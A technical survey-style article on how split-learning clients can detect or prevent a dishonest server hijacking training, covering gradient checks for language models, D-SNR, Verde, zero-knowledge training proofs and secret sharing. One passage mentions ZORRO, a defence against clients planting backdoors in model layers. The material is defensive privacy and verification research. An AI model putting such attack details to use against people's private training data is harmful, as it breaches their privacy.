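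### Language models

A language model is a classifier with very many classes, and its label is always the next token (a word or part of a word). In an April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues list all three checks as defences for fine-tuning language models with split learning. They mark methods designed for or tested on language models with an asterisk, but neither the three checks nor FSHA has one. There appears to be no published test of any of these checks on a language model, so the case for using them there is theoretical.

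One advantage of fine-tuning for the client is that the model already makes useful predictions at the first step. In the experiments of *Gradient Mirage*, Llama-3-8B reached a perplexity of 4.44 on programming exercises after ordinary fine-tuning, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. If there were exactly four such tokens, replacing the correct label with an unrelated token would turn the gradient at the final scores by 90 degrees and make it about 1.3 times as long. This contrast is much weaker than for an accurate image classifier, but a single batch contains thousands of tokens to average over.

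Comparing gradients by label is more complicated for language models. In an image classifier, each returned vector belongs to one example with one label. In a language model, later positions depend on earlier ones, so the vector for a token also reflects the labels of all the tokens after it. Two tokens that both precede "the" have the same label but may have different gradients. Common words recur often enough to provide plenty of pairs to compare, but nobody knows how large the gap would be.

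The training runs are also short. *Gradient Mirage* used 600 steps with eight sequences per batch. If the detection times for images carried over, SplitGuard's Voting rule would need most of the run to detect an attack. SplitOut would be fast enough, and clients often know the architecture it needs because the original model is public, but many would lack the memory for its local run.

Unlike an untrained client, a client with pretrained layers can also leave them unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe StreamSL, which freezes the client's layers to save time. The client never waits for gradients, so the server cannot hijack its layers. However, StreamSL also sends the labels, and with them the text, to the server. Freezing the layers in the private-label setup would avoid this, though a passive server could still attack the intermediate outputs.

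### Hiding labels can hide tampering

A client in the private-label setup may disguise its outgoing gradients so that a curious server cannot infer the labels from them. But an honest server computes its returned gradient from the one it receives, so the disguise may also remove the signal the client wants to check. *Gradient Mirage* does not test tamper detection and assumes that the server follows the protocol, so this conflict is an inference.

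The method leaves out some tokens and randomly changes the gradient's length and direction. In the main experiments, the client computed the outgoing gradient from 60% of the tokens but trained its own last layers on all of them. It multiplied each token's loss by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000, and divided the gradient that came back by 1,750, the average factor.

This protects the text well. On the programming exercises, an attacker recovered nearly all of the unprotected text. With the stronger of the two main settings, the overlap between the recovered and original text fell to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perplexity rose from 4.44 to 4.45.

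The missing tokens are a minor problem for a check, since the client knows which ones it left out, and the random factors hardly affect comparisons because they vary by only about 8% around their average. The change of direction is much more serious. *Gradient Mirage* draws the new direction from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. If the client does this separately for each token's 4,096 numbers, and the distribution's concentration equals the stated privacy budget, the cosine similarity between the original and disguised gradients is about 0.24 with a budget of 1,024 and about 0.12 with a budget of 512.

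The similarity between two disguised gradients shrinks by the square of that number, because each has its own noise. If same-label and different-label pairs differed by 0.4 before the noise, the difference would drop to about 0.02 with the weaker protection and 0.006 with the stronger one. The values will change somewhat as the gradients pass through the server's layers, but those layers cannot restore what the noise has removed. Gradients Scrutinizer requires a gap of at least 0.19 at the cut layer, so a client using this published threshold would probably accuse every honest server.

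The noise should affect SplitGuard less, since it adds up many gradients before comparing them and much of the noise cancels out. A SplitOut client could apply the same disguise during its local run, so that the reference gradients contain the same kind of noise. This would avoid false alarms but also widen the honest group, making an attack harder to spot.

The conflict affects more than one method. Liu and colleagues describe Marvell, a defence for two-class tasks that adds noise chosen to make the gradients of the two classes as hard to tell apart as possible. This noise obscures the difference that Gradients Scrutinizer checks for.

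The client might avoid this problem by comparing the returned gradients with the disguised gradients it sent instead of with the labels. It knows the disguised gradients exactly, including the noise, and an honest server's response has to depend on them. Pairs of gradients that were more alike when sent should tend to be more alike when returned. But with so much noise, almost all the sent gradients are nearly perpendicular, so the client would need a very large number of pairs to see the pattern. A hijacking server also receives the disguised gradients and could try to imitate the dependence.

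## Stronger verification: whole-model access, recomputation and cryptographic proof

Gradients that pass all three checks look like gradients of the agreed task, but a dishonest server may still have produced them. To know that the server did the agreed computation, a client has to do it itself, have someone else repeat it, or get a mathematical proof. The client can also hide its intermediate outputs so that a server gains little by hijacking the training.

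### Giving the client the whole model

A federated learning client has the whole model and computes the gradients itself, so the server cannot swap the loss. But the server still chooses the weights it sends, and a malicious server can alter them so that the gradient the client sends back reveals more about the client's examples.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023) examines which alterations a client can notice. Some attacks need the convolutional layers to pass the image on unchanged, which in ResNet-18 means resetting about 98% of the weights. A client can detect this by looking for convolution filters with a single nonzero entry.

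Other attacks suppress the gradients of all examples in a batch except one. The client normally sends the average over the batch, which gives some protection because it mixes the examples. If one example dominates, the average is practically that example's gradient. To detect this, the client computes a separate gradient for each example before it sends anything. Let $n_i(W)$ be the length of example $i$'s gradient for the weights $W$ of one layer. The disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio (D-SNR) is

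$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_W \frac{\max_i n_i(W)}{\sum_i n_i(W) - \max_i n_i(W)}$$

If all 64 gradients in a batch have the same length in every layer, the ratio is 1/63, or about 0.016. If one gradient has length 10 in some layer and the others each have length 0.01, the ratio is 10/0.63, or about 16, and the client can skip the round.

In tests by Garov and colleagues, D-SNR was unusually high whenever an attack of this kind succeeded. An overfitted model can also produce a high value without any tampering, so a high value shows that the model is vulnerable, not that the server is malicious. Skipping the round is sensible in either case. A low value is less informative, because Garov and colleagues also built an altered model that leaked images but had a D-SNR similar to an ordinary model's. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) describes another attack that stays below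 the alarm level.

So even a client that sees every weight can't be sure the model is harmless. And many clients chose split learning because they can't hold the whole model.

### Recomputing the server's work

A client that can run the server's layers on a single batch could do spot checks. After every step, the server would send a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any weight changes. Later the client would pick a few steps at random, ask for the weights before and after each one, and redo the computation with the intermediate outputs and labels it had sent. It would have to check the weight update as well as the returned gradient, because otherwise the server could pick weights that make the agreed loss produce a gradient useful for its attack, much as a malicious server can in federated learning.

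If the server tampers with a share $q$ of the steps and the client checks $m$ steps, the client misses the tampering with probability about $(1-q)^m$. Plain FSHA tampers with every step, so one check is enough. If the server tampers with one step in a hundred, the client needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching it. The method takes as much memory as SplitOut, and the server's owner has to reveal the weights.

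Refereed delegation is meant for clients without that memory. The client gives the same job to two or more providers and only investigates if their results differ. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted the idea to neural networks:

1. Each provider trains the model from the same starting weights and keeps hashes of its state at regular intervals.
2. If the final hashes agree, the client accepts the result.
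3. If they differ, a referee finds the first interval after which the hashes no longer match. The providers rerun this interval with more frequent hashes, and so on until a single training step remains.
4. The providers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if the dispute is about its output, reruns that operation alone.

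With 20 intervals per round, the search narrows from 8,000 steps to 400, then 20, then one. The providers rerun 421 steps, or about 5% of the training. The referee's single operation takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, so the client can be the referee.

The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest and return the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore stress that the providers must be unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

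*Verde* settles disputes after training, when a hijacking server would already have the client's images, so a split learning client would have to compare results at every step. It could send each intermediate output to two servers with identical layers, and update its own layers only if both return the same gradient. This would stop FSHA at the first tampered step, provided one server is honest. It would also double the client's communication and give a second company a copy of the intermediate outputs. Arun and colleagues did not design Verde for split learning, so this is an extrapolation.

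### Why honest machines disagree

Comparing hashes only works if two honest machines get exactly the same numbers, and normally they don't. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when computed from left to right. If the machine adds −100,000,000 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −100,000,000, because the format can only represent every eighth whole number at that size, and the total is 0.

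A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different processor models split it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same network on three types of processor with the same random seed and every setting for reproducible results switched on. The weights still diverged as training went on.

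Accepting small differences as a remedy lets a cheat exploit the tolerance. Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme in which a verifier reruns parts of the training and compares weights, has this problem, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several successful forgeries.

They instead make the results identical. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences. Occasionally two machines' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the auditor rounds the same way. This gave exactly the same weights on all three processors. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

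The main drawback is the size of the records. For ResNet-50, a network with 23 million weights, they were 96 MB per step after compression. That comes to about 7.5 TB over the experiment's 100 epochs, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded choices at each step.

*Verde* does not need the records because it fixes the order of the additions, but this leaves some of the processor's parallel capacity unused. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. With two providers, the total work is 3.3 to 9.5 times that of ordinary training. So far the method covers only 32-bit arithmetic on a single processor per provider, whereas large models are usually trained at lower precision on many processors.

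### Proving a training step

A cryptographic proof lets the client check the server's computation without a second provider or access to the server's weights. The server first commits to its weights by sending a short fingerprint of them, so it cannot change them later without detection. It then proves that it ran a particular computation on the committed weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the client learns nothing about the weights except that the server ran this computation on them.

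Neural networks mostly compute long sums of products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the sumcheck protocol, which lets a client verify such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the server claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. It adds them in pairs, which gives 4 and 6, and sends the straight line $4 + 2x$, which has these values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The client checks that 4 + 6 = 10, picks a random $x$, say 5, and calculates the line's value there, which is 14. At $x = 5$, the line from 3 to 4 reaches 8 and the line from 1 to 2 reaches 6, so the server now has to justify a sum of two numbers, 8 + 6 = 14, instead of four.

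A server that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a wrong line. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at a random $x$ the wrong line almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the server then has to prove in the next round. (Real proofs choose $x$ from a very large range and use curves instead of lines for sums of products.) Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The client checks the single value left at the end against the commitment. For operations that do not fit this pattern, the server proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

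*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system built on this basis. The trainer commits to the model and the dataset and proves every step of gradient descent. Each new proof also covers the earlier ones, so the proof does not grow with the length of training. In the preprint, proving one step on a batch of 16 images took 22 minutes for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, and checking the proof took 103 milliseconds.

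The published version is somewhat faster, taking 882 seconds for the proof and 218 for the commitment, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 has 3,125 steps, so committing to and proving every step would take about 40 days.

Later systems handle much larger models by proving only adapter fine-tuning, which trains small sets of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) do this for language models. The trainer can commit to the fixed weights once and reuse the commitment.

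| System | Model | Proving one step | Checking one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, published version | Image network, 10 million weights | 882 s, plus 218 s for the commitment | 0.13 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 s | 14 to 31% of the proving time |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, adapters of two sizes | 16.8 to 31.2 s | 0.008 s |

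The hardware and settings differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. At these rates, proving a 600-step fine-tuning run like those in *Gradient Mirage* would take 20 to 42 hours with *VeriLoRA* and 3 to 5 hours with *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*.

Checking a proof can also take the client a long time. When Xia and colleagues ran *VeriLoRA* on a model with 13 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens, the proof of one step took 327 seconds. Based on the percentages in the table, the client would need at least 45 seconds to check it.

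According to Xia and colleagues, proofs are slow partly because they replace the fast, low-precision arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, and partly because they must cover every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocates about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total. It fits on one 80 GB processor only because it works through the layers one at a time. Proofs of a model's answers, which need no backpropagation, are much more advanced. Xia and colleagues list a system by the company Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights.

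Some researchers avoid proving the training steps. Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to a finished model and then prove how well it scores on test data that an auditor chooses afterwards. They estimate 131 seconds for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training was. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the proof of the whole training process with one that takes less computation. Such proofs can expose a trainer who delivers a bad model, but a hijacking server can train a good model separately and prove its score truthfully. To rule out hijacking, a proof has to cover the returned gradients.

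Specialised processors can attest which program they are running, which is faster than using cryptographic proofs. However, the client must trust the manufacturer, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one processor.

### Proofs from the server to the client

*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) is a proof system for split learning that guards against malicious clients who plant backdoors in their layers before passing them on. Each client must inspect its layers for signs of a backdoor and prove to the server that it did so correctly. This adds less than 10 seconds for client layers with a million weights. Sheybani and colleagues do not check the server because they expect it to protect its reputation.

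Proofs in the other direction would need more, because the server would have to prove the training itself and not just an inspection of some weights. It would have to:

1. commit to starting weights that the client can accept, for example ones generated from an agreed random seed;
2. prove at each step that the returned gradient follows from the committed weights, the client's intermediate output and the agreed loss;
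3. commit to its new weights and prove that they are the correct update of the old ones.

In the private-label setup, the second proof would start from the gradient that the client sends. Unlike the prover in Kaizen, the server would not need to commit to a dataset, because the client knows its intermediate outputs, its labels and the returned gradient. When clients take turns, each would pass the server's latest commitment to the next client along with the layers.

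The client would have to wait for each proof before updating its layers, or risk following a false gradient. With Kaizen's published times, the wait would be about 1,100 seconds (18 minutes) per step. The server could instead commit to every step and prove only one in a hundred, which the client would choose at random after the commitment. This would catch plain FSHA within about 300 steps with 95% probability. But if the commitments still took 218 seconds per step, the average time per step would only fall to about 227 seconds. No published system seems to offer such proofs for split learning.

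### Hiding the intermediate output

*Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) proposes a way to prevent hijacking instead of detecting it. The client adds a secret random mask to each number in its intermediate output and sends the result to two servers. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100, the output is 7 and the mask is 58. The servers receive 65, which could equally have come from any other output with a different mask.

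The servers then have to compute with numbers they cannot read. For the ReLU layers, they use function secret sharing, which splits a function $f$ into two parts with $f_0(x) + f_1(x) = f(x)$. Neither part reveals $f$ on its own. Here $f$ removes the mask and applies ReLU, and each server evaluates one part. For the fully connected layers, the servers use a standard technique for multiplying numbers that are split into shares between them.

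The method relies on strong assumptions. The two servers must not collude, since together they could recover the outputs, and an attacker may control at most one of them. The servers also receive the labels. Khan and colleagues assume that the controlled server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol. A server that hijacks the training breaks the protocol, so their security proof does not really cover the attack in the paper's title.

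The method probably still makes FSHA much harder, because a single server cannot decode the client's outputs or feed them to a discriminator. However, the protocol does not stop that server from disrupting the client's training by adding an error to its share of the gradient.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with a small network with two convolutional layers on the client and two fully connected layers on the servers. Training for ten epochs took between 161 and 220 minutes, compared with 1.4 minutes for ordinary split learning. Accuracy fell from about 99.3% to 97%, so the network made roughly four times as many mistakes. Communication doubled from 667 to 1,336 MB, not counting preparatory messages of 0.12 MB per batch, which add about 560 MB over the 4,680 batches.

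In their 2025 survey, Khan and Michalas write that this approach "remains far from practical implementation". They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on encrypted outputs. But the protocols they describe, by Khan, Nguyen and others, leave the server with just one fully connected layer, which defeats much of the purpose of split learning.

Despite its limits, secret sharing addresses a problem that no proof of correct computation can solve. A server that returns honest gradients but reconstructs images from stored copies of what the client sends, as in SDAR, could attach a valid proof to every gradient. A zero-knowledge proof would hide the server's weights from the client, but neither it nor recomputation would stop the server from seeing everything the client sends.

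Secret sharing hides the outputs from each server but does not let the client check that the returned gradient is correct. A client that wants both secrecy and verification would also need each server to prove that it processed its share correctly. These proofs would add time to a method that already takes more than a hundred times as long as ordinary split learning.
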